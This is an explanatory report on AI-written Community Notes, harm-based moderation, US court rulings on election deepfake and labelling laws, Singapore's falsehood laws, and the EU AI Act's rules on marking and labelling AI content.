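The most active program is X's own Community Writer. Two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. One of these other models compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a draft claims that a photograph is old, the cited page must contain that exact picture. The program monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to reach "Helpful" status. It wrote 52% of the notes that reached that status in June 2026.

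Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among politically central raters, the AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, more steeply on the right. But only 13% of the AI notes reached "Helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human notes.

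Timing probably explains much of this contradiction. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters also credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. But when raters gave a note less than full marks, they tagged AI notes as "incorrect" about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%, not a significant difference). The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can write notes people approve of, but it doesn't show that those notes are more accurate.

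In February 2026, X also introduced a system in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision made the notes more helpful. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. Even so, just 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached "Helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. A shortage of raters seems to be part of the reason, since half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer.

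### Harm rules

A platform's harm rule defines a kind of content, such as threats or the publication of someone's home address. Users report posts that may break the rule, and classifiers (programs trained on examples that people have labelled) search for others. The platform may act automatically when a classifier gives a post a very high score, and send less certain cases to a human moderator, who compares the post with the rule. The evidence is mostly the post and its context. A moderator dealing with a threat may need to know who sent it, to whom and whether it was a joke, but doesn't need to establish that any factual claim is false.

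The harassment check for AI note writers is a small example. Its classifier was trained on earlier Community Notes and the tags raters gave them, so it reproduces those raters' sense of what counts as abuse.

Judgement enters when the platform writes the definition, when people label the examples, and again when someone sets the score at which to act. Suppose a classifier gives a reliable probability *p* that a post breaks a rule. Removing the post does less expected damage than leaving it up when

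*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

where *C* is the cost of removing a harmless post and *H* is the cost of leaving a harmful one up. If the platform considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should remove posts from a probability of 10%. If it considers wrongful removal three times as bad, it should wait for 75%. The classifier can't supply these costs.

Once an institution knows a claim is false, it can also ask whether the claim is harmful. In *Fact checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) offers fact-checkers a model for this that requires two kinds of evidence. Research must show that similar claims have caused the same harm before, and evidence about the claim, its audience and the context must show that the conditions for that harm exist now. Neither a false belief nor a brief emotional reaction is enough by itself to establish harm.

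Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, applied the model to 112 items checked by Full Fact that might have involved AI. All were false in some way, and 94 were substantively misleading, but only 46 had a substantive potential to cause specific harm. Among the other 66 items, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, 19 concerned trivial topics and 24 had convinced too few people. In the remaining six, the people who believed the claim lacked the means or the motive to act on it. Full Fact chose which items to check, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, the results show how much judging harm depends on facts about the audience that aren't needed to check whether a claim is true.

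The same 112 cases also show that fact-checkers can judge content false without first establishing how it was made. The fact-checks stated unequivocally in only 33 cases that AI was involved, and in another 13 they called it almost certain.

### Unresolved claims, predictions, satire and misleading truths

When the evidence is inconclusive, a fact-checker can publish an article that leaves the question open, as Thompson did with the reported robbery of the elderly couple in France. Community Notes has no equivalent verdict. A note stays at "Needs More Ratings" if the camps disagree about it or if hardly anyone has seen it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than 10 ratings. Li and Bakker's AI writer declined to write for lack of evidence on 6.9% of the posts it retrieved.

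A mixed answer from Grok does not reliably show that a question is open. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity re-examine a sample of these answers, it found the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 cases it could resolve. Moderators may be able to apply a harm rule without settling whether a claim is true. For example, they can remove a call to attack a crime suspect before anyone knows whether the suspect is guilty.

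A fact-checker can't yet establish whether a prediction is true, but can test the figures behind it. If a politician predicts that a hospital will close because it has lost half its nurses, the fact-checker can use staffing records to check that loss. On Community Notes, raters can mark a note down as "opinion or speculation", which gives contributors a reason to dispute the figures rather than the forecast. Judging whether a post is harmful also partly means predicting what people will do after they see it.

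Satire is often literally false, but it misleads only people who take it literally. AI has had trouble with satire. In Li and Bakker's experiment, 36.6% of the ratings below "Helpful" for AI notes tagged the note as "not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes. Raters often chose this tag because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim, even though the researchers had given it information about the author and the audience's reactions. X's Community Writer factors in whether the author is a known parody account, but that doesn't help with jokes from other accounts.

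Community Notes is better suited to posts that are true but misleading, because contributors judge whether a post is "potentially misleading", not only whether it is false. Among notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true, Wack and Warren found that 37.4% addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail and did not dispute the central claim. In such cases, Grok's verdict and the note could both be correct, but a reader who saw only the word "true" would miss what was misleading about the post.

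## Can election law require a label where it cannot punish a falsehood?

When a US state requires a label on election content or punishes someone for a false claim, courts test the law against the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Judges have generally let states require advertisements to name whoever paid for them, but have not let states punish false political claims. A compulsory label on a deepfake is a short factual notice, like a sponsor's name, but the state imposes it because of what the content shows, as it does when it punishes a false claim. Federal judges in California and Hawaii have struck down such label requirements along with the bans they were part of.

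### Sponsors' names and false claims

In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made campaigns disclose their donors and spending. It applied *exacting scrutiny*, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important public interest. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Court struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations, but eight of the nine justices upheld the rule that a television advertisement must state on screen, for at least four seconds, who is responsible for it. The majority reasoned that disclosure helps voters weigh a message and does not stop anyone from speaking.

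Courts have limited disclosure rules too. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995) the Supreme Court held that she had a right to stay anonymous. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge when it applies to an organised campaign that pays for its message than when it applies to an individual or a publisher.

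The leading case on false claims is United States v. Alvarez (2012). Xavier Alvarez had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law and refused to treat false speech as a category of speech unprotected by the First Amendment. The government can still punish fraud and defamation, which involve a specific harm to someone.

Lower courts soon applied the same reasoning to elections. In 281 Care Committee v. Arneson (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot questions. Ohio had a similar law on false statements about candidates. The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to accuse Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The Supreme Court allowed the group to challenge the law in 2014, and another appeals court struck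 it down two years later.

Both appeals courts used *strict scrutiny*, the hardest test for a speech law and one that few laws pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

### How states have used labels in deepfake laws

The state laws behind the main rulings are all bans, but they differ in how a label affects the liability of someone who would otherwise break the law.

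| Law | What it prohibits | What a label does |
|---|---|---|
| **California, AB 2839** | Deceptive digital media about candidates or voting that is likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | Permits parody, and candidates' deepfakes of themselves |
| **Hawaii, Act 191** | Deceptive digital media that supports or opposes a candidate or ballot measure, shared with reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Permits any media the law would otherwise prohibit |
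| **Minnesota, 2023 deepfake law** | Realistic deepfakes shared before an election, without the person's consent, to injure a candidate or influence the result | Nothing in the text, but a parody label can affect whether a video counts as a deepfake |

None of these laws simply requires a notice on every political advertisement made with AI, so the rulings are indirect evidence about whether a plain AI labelling requirement would survive a court challenge.

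### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, which Elon Musk reshared. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, found Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw such content. Kohls challenged the law, AB 2839, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

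AB 2839 applied to "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or visual media that someone had deliberately created or altered by digital means and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It covered depictions of candidates and officials doing or saying things they had not, and altered images of ballots, voting machines and polling places. The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, and could sue even a person who had only republished it.

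Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways.

- **By content.** It applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and ballots, and separated lawful from unlawful speech by whether it was true or false.
- **By viewpoint.** A deepfake that made a candidate look corrupt could be illegal, but one that made the same candidate look heroic could not.
- **By speaker.** Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters could show deceptive content with one. Other people had no such option unless their work was satire or parody.

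The first of these was enough to trigger strict scrutiny. California replied that AB 2839 resembled the accepted rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed, because only the person whose reputation was harmed can sue for defamation, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and almost anyone could sue under it.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The legislature had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary. But the judge thought a narrower law could serve that interest. It could cover only false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or only demonstrable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Or it could allow lawsuits only from candidates who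 had suffered real harm.

The state could also leave the problem to fact-checkers and other speakers. The plaintiffs' expert named Community Notes and Grok as solutions that already worked at scale, and Mendez found no substantial evidence from California that such alternatives would fail. His finding rested partly on the burden of proof, since strict scrutiny requires the state to show that less restrictive methods do not work. Most proposed notes in Li and Bakker's experiment never reached "Helpful" status, so a state with better evidence could argue that corrections often never appear.

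The law was also too vague. Mendez gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate promises open borders. It might please the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else, so whether it "harms" the campaign depends on who watches it. At the hearing, even the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video.

### Why the parody label failed too

AB 2839 permitted satire and parody that carried a notice that the media had been manipulated for that purpose. California argued that the judge should treat the notice as an ordinary political disclosure, like a sponsor's name, and apply the easier test.

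Mendez treated the label rule as *compelled speech*, a legal requirement to say something. Humorists' work is creative, so an official notice would change the work itself and, in the judge's phrase, "kill the joke". The notice also had to be so large that it would often fill the whole screen. Even an accurate and uncontroversial notice can be unlawful if it is too burdensome. Mendez cited an earlier ruling against San Francisco, which had wanted health warnings to fill 20% of each sugary-drink advertisement.

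California then asked Mendez to remove the size rule and keep the notice. The judge refused, because the remaining rule would have made satirists label their work but not people who made serious deepfakes to deceive. A law requiring labels on all deceptive media would avoid that objection, but it would still compel speech. Mendez relied on X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, Hawaii and other western states, held that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

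This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Citizens United, where the Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny and upheld a required statement on political advertisements. A higher court might distinguish the two cases by reasoning that a sponsor's name identifies the speaker, while a parody notice tells the audience how to interpret what they are watching. The California case went to the Ninth Circuit as No. 25-6138. Mendez's order protects only the three named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839.

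A companion law, AB 2655, required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress could remove that conflict by amending Section 230, but it could not remove the First Amendment problems with AB 2839.

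### Hawaii's wider label

Hawaii's law was a closer test of labelling, because a disclaimer exempted any covered media, serious or satirical. The state could argue that the law silenced nobody who added the notice. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected the law in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* on 30 January 2026.

The notice had to appear throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text in it. In an audio clip, someone had to read it aloud at the beginning and the end. A creator who used existing media also had to cite the originals. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Under Act 191, the image would have needed a disclaimer in letters at least as large as those on the sign. Park held that the exemption was itself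 a content-based rule, since it let O'Brien speak only if she changed her message.

Hawaii required a notice stating that the media had been manipulated by technical means and that it showed something that did not occur. The first statement is about how the content was made, and the second is about whether it is true. To decide whether the notice was required, an official would have had to judge whether the depicted event happened, whether a reasonable viewer would believe it, and whether the person who shared it had recklessly ignored the risk of changing votes. A rule that applied whenever AI made the image would require none of these judgments.

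Park found this last standard especially vague, because speakers would have to guess how an official might assess the risk. The law was also very broad. It covered changes made with any "digital technology", which it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by only one person. Breaking it was a crime, and a candidate or a voters' organisation could ask a court to stop a post even if injury or deception was only likely. Unlike Mendez in the California case, Park did not find viewpoint discrimination in the law's text, but expected it in practice because no candidate would sue over a deepfake that won them votes.

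Park also thought Hawaii had less restrictive options. The state could answer deepfakes with accurate information, teach people to recognise them, or rely on existing laws against defamation and election fraud. The state's expert argued that deepfakes are memorable and spread too fast for corrections to work, and the plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation. Park did not settle this dispute and found only that corrections appeared viable. The state's expert agreed that education helps but said it would cost more than a ban. Under the First Amendment, that extra cost does not justify restricting speech.

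One of the plaintiffs' proposals was a government database or committee that would track and flag deceptive content. Officials would have to judge what is false, which supporters of provenance labels hope to avoid. The constitutional difference is that creators remain free to speak when an official announces that their video is fake, but not when they are made to print that announcement on the video themselves. So American law can give the government more room to publish its own judgements of truth than to order people to carry labels.

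Another deepfake law failed in court in September 2026, when Judge Susan Watters ruled in favour of a political action committee accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, Daily Montanan).

### Minnesota and the voluntary parody label

Minnesota's law has no exception for parody and no official disclaimer. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the other conditions in the table are met. A "deep fake" must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the depicted person really said or did what it shows. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to the periods before party conventions and after absentee voting begins, and it requires state or local candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

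Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend it. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces much of the opinion in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*. Kohls had labelled the Harris video "PARODY" and disclosed that it contained digitally generated or edited material. The judges reasoned that a viewer who saw the parody label could not reasonably take its statements as fact, so the video was not a deepfake under the law. Kohls therefore faced no threat of prosecution and lacked *standing*, the personal stake a plaintiff needs in order to sue.

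Kohls also argued that the law would deter other people from sharing the videos. But users had reshared this video more than 240,000 times, and Kohls offered no evidence that the law had deterred anyone.

Franson did have standing, because she had shared Musk's copy of the video, which had no parody label. She still lost, since she waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The ruling didn't address whether the law is constitutional, and Minnesota can keep enforcing it for now.

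Kohls chose the wording and size of the label that protected him, so it was not compelled. In California, Mendez had concluded that similar videos would break AB 2839 if they lacked the official notice. The Minnesota approach seems easier to defend on compulsion, but it may not extend to a label that reads only "AI-generated". Viewers can tell from a parody label that the candidate did not really say the words, but they cannot tell this from an AI label, because AI can also illustrate something a candidate did say. The protection also disappears if someone shares the video without the label, as Musk and Franson did.

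The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that the Eighth Circuit denied a rehearing and that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., the owner of X. When a court reaches the constitutional question, Minnesota will need evidence that corrections are not enough, which California and Hawaii both failed to provide. In one attempt, Minnesota submitted an expert declaration in which Jeff Hancock, a professor, argued that free speech was not enough to counter deepfakes. The judge excluded the whole declaration because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented.

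X Corp. v. Ellison has moved slowly too. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the judge paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over, but let its platform immunity claim continue. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing for the immunity claim, according to FindLaw, while the free speech claim remained. X then amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution. If Ellison succeeds, the law could remain in force without any court having decided whether it is constitutional.

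### Would a narrower ban on falsehoods survive?

A different Minnesota law looks much like the kind Mendez recommended. It applies within 60 days of an election to information that the speaker knows is materially false and intends to use to stop someone from voting. Its examples include false claims about the time and place of an election and the rules on who may vote. The law applies whether or not the speaker used AI.

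A Minnesota statute lets people with felony convictions vote as soon as they leave prison. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, a group that campaigns on election integrity, believes the statute violates the state constitution, and wanted to say that these people cannot vote until they finish their whole sentence, including any supervised release. On 20 August 2026, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction that protects the group and its members.

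Minnesota argued that the First Amendment protects opinions about who *should* be able to vote, but not false statements about who *is* eligible. The court answered that facts and opinions are hard to separate in this dispute, because one side relies on a statute and the other on the constitution. It also found no historical tradition of denying protection to false statements about voting, although there is one for fraud and defamation. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the law failed because it was both too broad and too narrow.

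The law restricted too much speech because Minnesota had an easy alternative. The state has the names and contact details of everyone on supervised release, so it could call, text or email them the correct rule. The law also let private citizens sue if they claimed an injury, which invited political opponents to file abusive cases. And it restricted too little because it punished people for discouraging eligible voters but not for encouraging ineligible ones. The group could have advertised that 16-year-olds can vote, but not that people on supervised release cannot vote.

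The court also objected to letting judges stop speech in advance if there was a "reasonable basis" to expect a violation. With only 60 days before an election, a temporary order could silence someone until their message no longer mattered.

This makes Mendez's advice look less safe than it did in 2025, but does not rule it out. The Eighth Circuit decided only how the law applied to this group, at a preliminary stage, and the dispute concerned a contested legal question. A text message that gives voters the wrong election date is a much clearer falsehood. In a 2018 Minnesota case, the Supreme Court wrote that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. But the Eighth Circuit reads this as allowing only laws that otherwise satisfy the First Amendment, so even a ban on false election dates might need to pass strict scrutiny. If a legislature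 narrows a ban to avoid covering too much, it also risks leaving out similar falsehoods, which gives opponents another argument against the ban.

### What kind of AI label might survive?

The best option is probably a short notice on paid campaign advertisements that contain a realistic AI-generated image or voice, whatever the advertisement's message. Officials would not need to decide whether the depicted event happened or which candidate it hurt. The notice could be as brief as the four-second sponsor statement that the Supreme Court upheld. Because the requirement would cover only paid campaigning, it would mostly not affect individual humorists.

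Supporters could argue that AI use, like sponsorship, is a fact about an advertisement that voters can't reliably see for themselves. Opponents could cite Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their collections went to charity, even though that information was factual and useful. They could add that sponsorship rules help expose corruption and enforce spending laws, which an AI label does not do. The label may also make the audience doubt an accurate message, as readers did in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. A campaign that used AI to illustrate a true claim could complain that the state had forced it to undermine its own advertisement.

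The rulings from California, Hawaii and Minnesota don't settle which argument is right. In the western states, X Corp. v. Bonta favors opponents if judges treat campaign advertising as non-commercial speech governed by that decision rather than by Citizens United. A judge could also object that a rule limited to paid advertisements leaves out posts like Kohls's, which can deceive just as many people.

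### Singapore's corrections and deepfake ban

Singapore gives officials powers that US courts would be very unlikely to accept. Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019, a minister can order a person to publish a correction if the minister judges that the person has posted a false statement of fact and that the order is in the public interest. The recipient can ask the minister to cancel the order and then appeal to the High Court, but normally has to comply in the meantime. During an election, senior civil servants use these powers in place of ministers, who may be candidates themselves.

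Minnesota could text voters the correct rule, and Hawaii could publish a list of fake videos. Singapore's correction appears with the original claim, so it reaches people who see the post but might never see a separate database. But the speaker has to publish a judgement they may reject, and a minister makes that judgement before any court reviews it.

Singapore's parliament passed a separate ban on election deepfakes in October 2024. The ban runs from the formal start of an election until the polls close, and covers online election advertising that uses digitally generated or altered material to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. It prohibits flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones, so it avoids the viewpoint discrimination that Mendez found in California's law. Under US doctrine it would still be content-based, because it applies only to depictions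 of candidates and depends on whether those depictions are false.

Both laws require officials to rule on facts, and neither relies on a provenance label. Abbas and colleagues find that new laws around the world increasingly target specific harms such as deepfakes and election interference, whereas earlier laws often banned false information in general. US courts have objected to officials ruling on truth, and courts in India and Mongolia have invalidated measures that gave the state that power.

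To apply Singapore's deepfake ban, officials need to know what the candidate really said or did. The candidate is often the best witness, and can declare to the election authorities that a clip is false. But a candidate embarrassed by a genuine recording has a strong motive to call it fake, so the law makes a knowingly false declaration an offence.

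## Can a labelling law avoid judging content?

Singapore's officials would not need to investigate what a candidate really said if the law required a label on everything AI made. The European Union's AI Act comes close to such a rule in one respect, because it requires AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output, whatever that output shows. Its rules on visible labels cover only deepfakes and some published text. Much harmless content therefore needs no visible label, but someone has to judge which content does.

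### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes *providers*, which put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, from *deployers*, which use one under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that makes a video with AI is a deployer. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content is neither a provider nor a deployer.

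| Duty | Who must comply | What it covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine-readable marking** | Providers | AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the input |
| **Deepfake label** | Deployers | Images, audio and video that meet the Act's definition of a deepfake | Evident satire, art and fiction can carry a less intrusive notice |
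| **Text label** | Deployers | Published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

All three duties have an exception for uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime. Article 50 also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and deployers to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions.

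To satisfy the first duty, the provider must both mark the content and give people a way to detect the mark. People must be able to recognise the visible labels without a tool, so an advertiser can't rely on the watermark that an image generator added.

Providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. Deployers had no grace period. They don't have to label deepfakes they generated before 2 August, but they must label older AI text if they publish it on or after that date and no exception applies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

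### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but doesn't prescribe a technique. Six independent experts set out the details in a voluntary code, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 June 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section for providers and one for deployers, and adds no duties to those in the Act.

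Providers that sign the Code generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements. They must also offer detection tools, usually free of charge, and make watermark detection work across companies' systems by 2 February 2027. The Code encourages providers to let users apply a visible label directly in the program (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Deployers can use a ready-made EU icon.

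In July the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. National authorities can still investigate what signatories do, so the Code is not a safe harbour, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the Code's. The Code will therefore probably set the standard even for companies that reject it.

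The Code mostly covers how to mark and label content. Companies have to consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, for what counts as a deepfake or as ordinary editing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

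### Where the law considers only origin

A provider can mark an image without knowing whether it is accurate or whether it will deceive anyone. The European Commission states that marking is about how content was made, not who made it, so providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. They also don't have to record a full history of edits.

The guidelines also separate labels from decisions about legality. If someone reports a labelled deepfake for infringing a trademark, the platform should apply trademark law as it would without the label, so an honest label is no defence. By the same reasoning, a missing label should not count as evidence of infringement.

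Some harms have their own rules. On 2 December, the day the grace period for marking ended, a ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the fine for a missing mark. A label would do little for the person in such a picture, who can be humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake.

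Marking does involve one kind of judgement, because of the exception for editing. The exception doesn't cover edits that materially change the "meaning, style or intent" of the content. A tool that removes dust spots or blurs faces is exempt, but one that removes a person from a photograph is not if the removal changes what the picture means. Darkening a picture slightly is exempt, but darkening it enough to change its message is not. Because the test is whether the meaning changed, an edit that made a misleading picture more accurate could also fall outside the exception.

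Software can't always identify which of its edits matter. A provider can avoid this problem by marking more than the law requires. For example, the guidelines require marks on AI summaries but exempt AI translations. Anthropic's watermark appears in Claude's translations anyway.

### What counts as a deepfake

Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered. It must resemble something "existing", such as a person, place or event, and it must be content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake.

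According to the guidelines, *authenticity* is whether content is what it purports to be in its source or the way it was created, and *truthfulness* is whether what it shows is factually correct. The definition joins the two with "or", which suggests that a video that looks like a camera recording can meet the definition simply because no camera recorded it, without anyone ruling on whether the event took place.

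The content's message, setting and likely audience matter, but the deployer's intentions don't. If children or elderly people are likely to see a video, it may be enough that the video would fool them. Three of the Commission's examples show how difficult these factors can be to assess.

An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake. Although the tower exists, the guidelines exclude scenes that defy nature and have no potential to mislead. The provider of the image generator still has to mark the file.

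The Commission counts a video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech to an audience as a deepfake, and doesn't specify what the speech contains. If looking like a genuine recording is enough, the video needs a label whether it flatters the politician, damages them or repeats their real views word for word. Unlike California's deepfake law, the rule therefore doesn't favour one side. An official has to decide whether the video looks real, but doesn't have to investigate what the politician really said.

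A real car against an AI-generated background is the borderline case. The Commission says that such an advertisement is not a deepfake as long as it is unlikely to mislead people about the car's appearance, characteristics or use. If a manufacturer photographs a small city car and uses AI to place it on a street in Rome, the picture needs no label. If the manufacturer places the same car halfway up a rocky mountain track, the need for a label depends on whether the car could get there and whether buyers would take the picture as evidence that it could. AI did the same job in both pictures, so their origin can't determine whether they need a label. Someone has to know what the car can do and judge whether the advertisement is misleading.

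### Satire has to be evident

A deepfake in an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but the deployer can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. This rule is less strict than California's requirement for a notice on parody, which a judge rejected as compelled speech partly because the notice could fill the screen.

Someone has to decide whether the joke is obvious. Under the guidelines, that depends on the style of the work, where it appears and what its audience expects. One example they give is an altered image of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock that politician's decisions. A deadpan imitation of a news report might also be satire, but it would need the ordinary label if viewers could be unsure whether it was. A deepfake that is both informative and creative is treated as informative.

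This is a judgement about what an audience will understand, and a regulator could make it without deciding whether the politician deserves the mockery. But it leaves satirists uncertain. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Code gives no detailed guidance on what the lighter disclosure should look like.

### Text that a person has checked

The Act's definition of a deepfake doesn't cover text, so text has its own rule. AI-generated text on politics, public health or another matter of public interest needs a label unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

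The Commission treats fact-checking as a minimum requirement of that review. Correcting the grammar, quickly approving the text or having another AI system check it is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

Suppose two newspapers publish AI summaries of the same town council decision, but only one has an editor check its summary against the facts. Only the unchecked summary needs a label, although AI wrote both. The label therefore indicates the lack of checking more than the use of AI.

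A regulator has to establish whether a competent person carried out a real check, but not whether either summary is true. The guidelines don't withdraw the exception merely because that person missed a mistake. The law leaves the publisher to judge whether a summary is true, and exempts publishers that do so from the labelling requirement.

### Labels under the Digital Services Act

The platforms that host AI content have separate duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections. One measure they may take, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently label any "generated or manipulated" image, audio or video that appreciably resembles existing people, things or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The article also mentions a simple tool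 that lets users indicate such content themselves.

The wording is close to the AI Act's definition of a deepfake but doesn't mention AI, so it can cover a video that someone spliced by hand, which Article 50 does not cover. The false-appearance test then matters more, because the use of AI no longer limits what might need a label.

Neither provision would normally cover a genuine old photograph presented as today's news, since nobody generated or manipulated the image. Fact-checkers see many such images, so the gap is large. Closing it would require a rule about captions and claims, which would bring the law much closer to judging whether content is true.

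Platforms have to reduce the risks, but Article 35 lets them choose measures other than labelling. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines an EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. Of about 153 million reports filed under "synthetic media" by April 2026, some 130 million recorded a removal and only 1.4 million a label. But platforms may apply many labels they don't report there, and a removal filed under "synthetic media" doesn't show that the platform removed the content because it was synthetic.

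### Is there a clean line between human and AI work?

Germani and Spitale object that "AI-generated" poorly describes much of what people make with AI. One of their examples is *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. Colamedici wrote some passages, generated others with ChatGPT and Claude, and edited them together until, by his account, nobody could say who had written what. A label would have to call the book either AI-generated or not, and either description would be misleading.

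Germani and Spitale note that watermarks don't fade in proportion to human work. An artist might generate a rough image and spend a week painting over it. If the watermark survives, a detector treats the picture as AI-made, and if it doesn't, the AI's part goes undetected. Germani and Spitale would prefer a short written disclosure of what AI did and who checked the result. They accept that watermarks suit fully automated output, such as posts by bots, and that written disclosures could not cover billions of items.

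The best reply is that a legal threshold only has to be workable. The law needs an age of adulthood, even though nobody becomes mature overnight at eighteen. Under Article 50, marking depends on whether AI generated something or materially changed it, and visible labels also depend on the tests for deepfakes and unchecked text. Neither requires measuring how much of a work AI made.

Three of Germani and Spitale's own examples come out fairly well under these rules.

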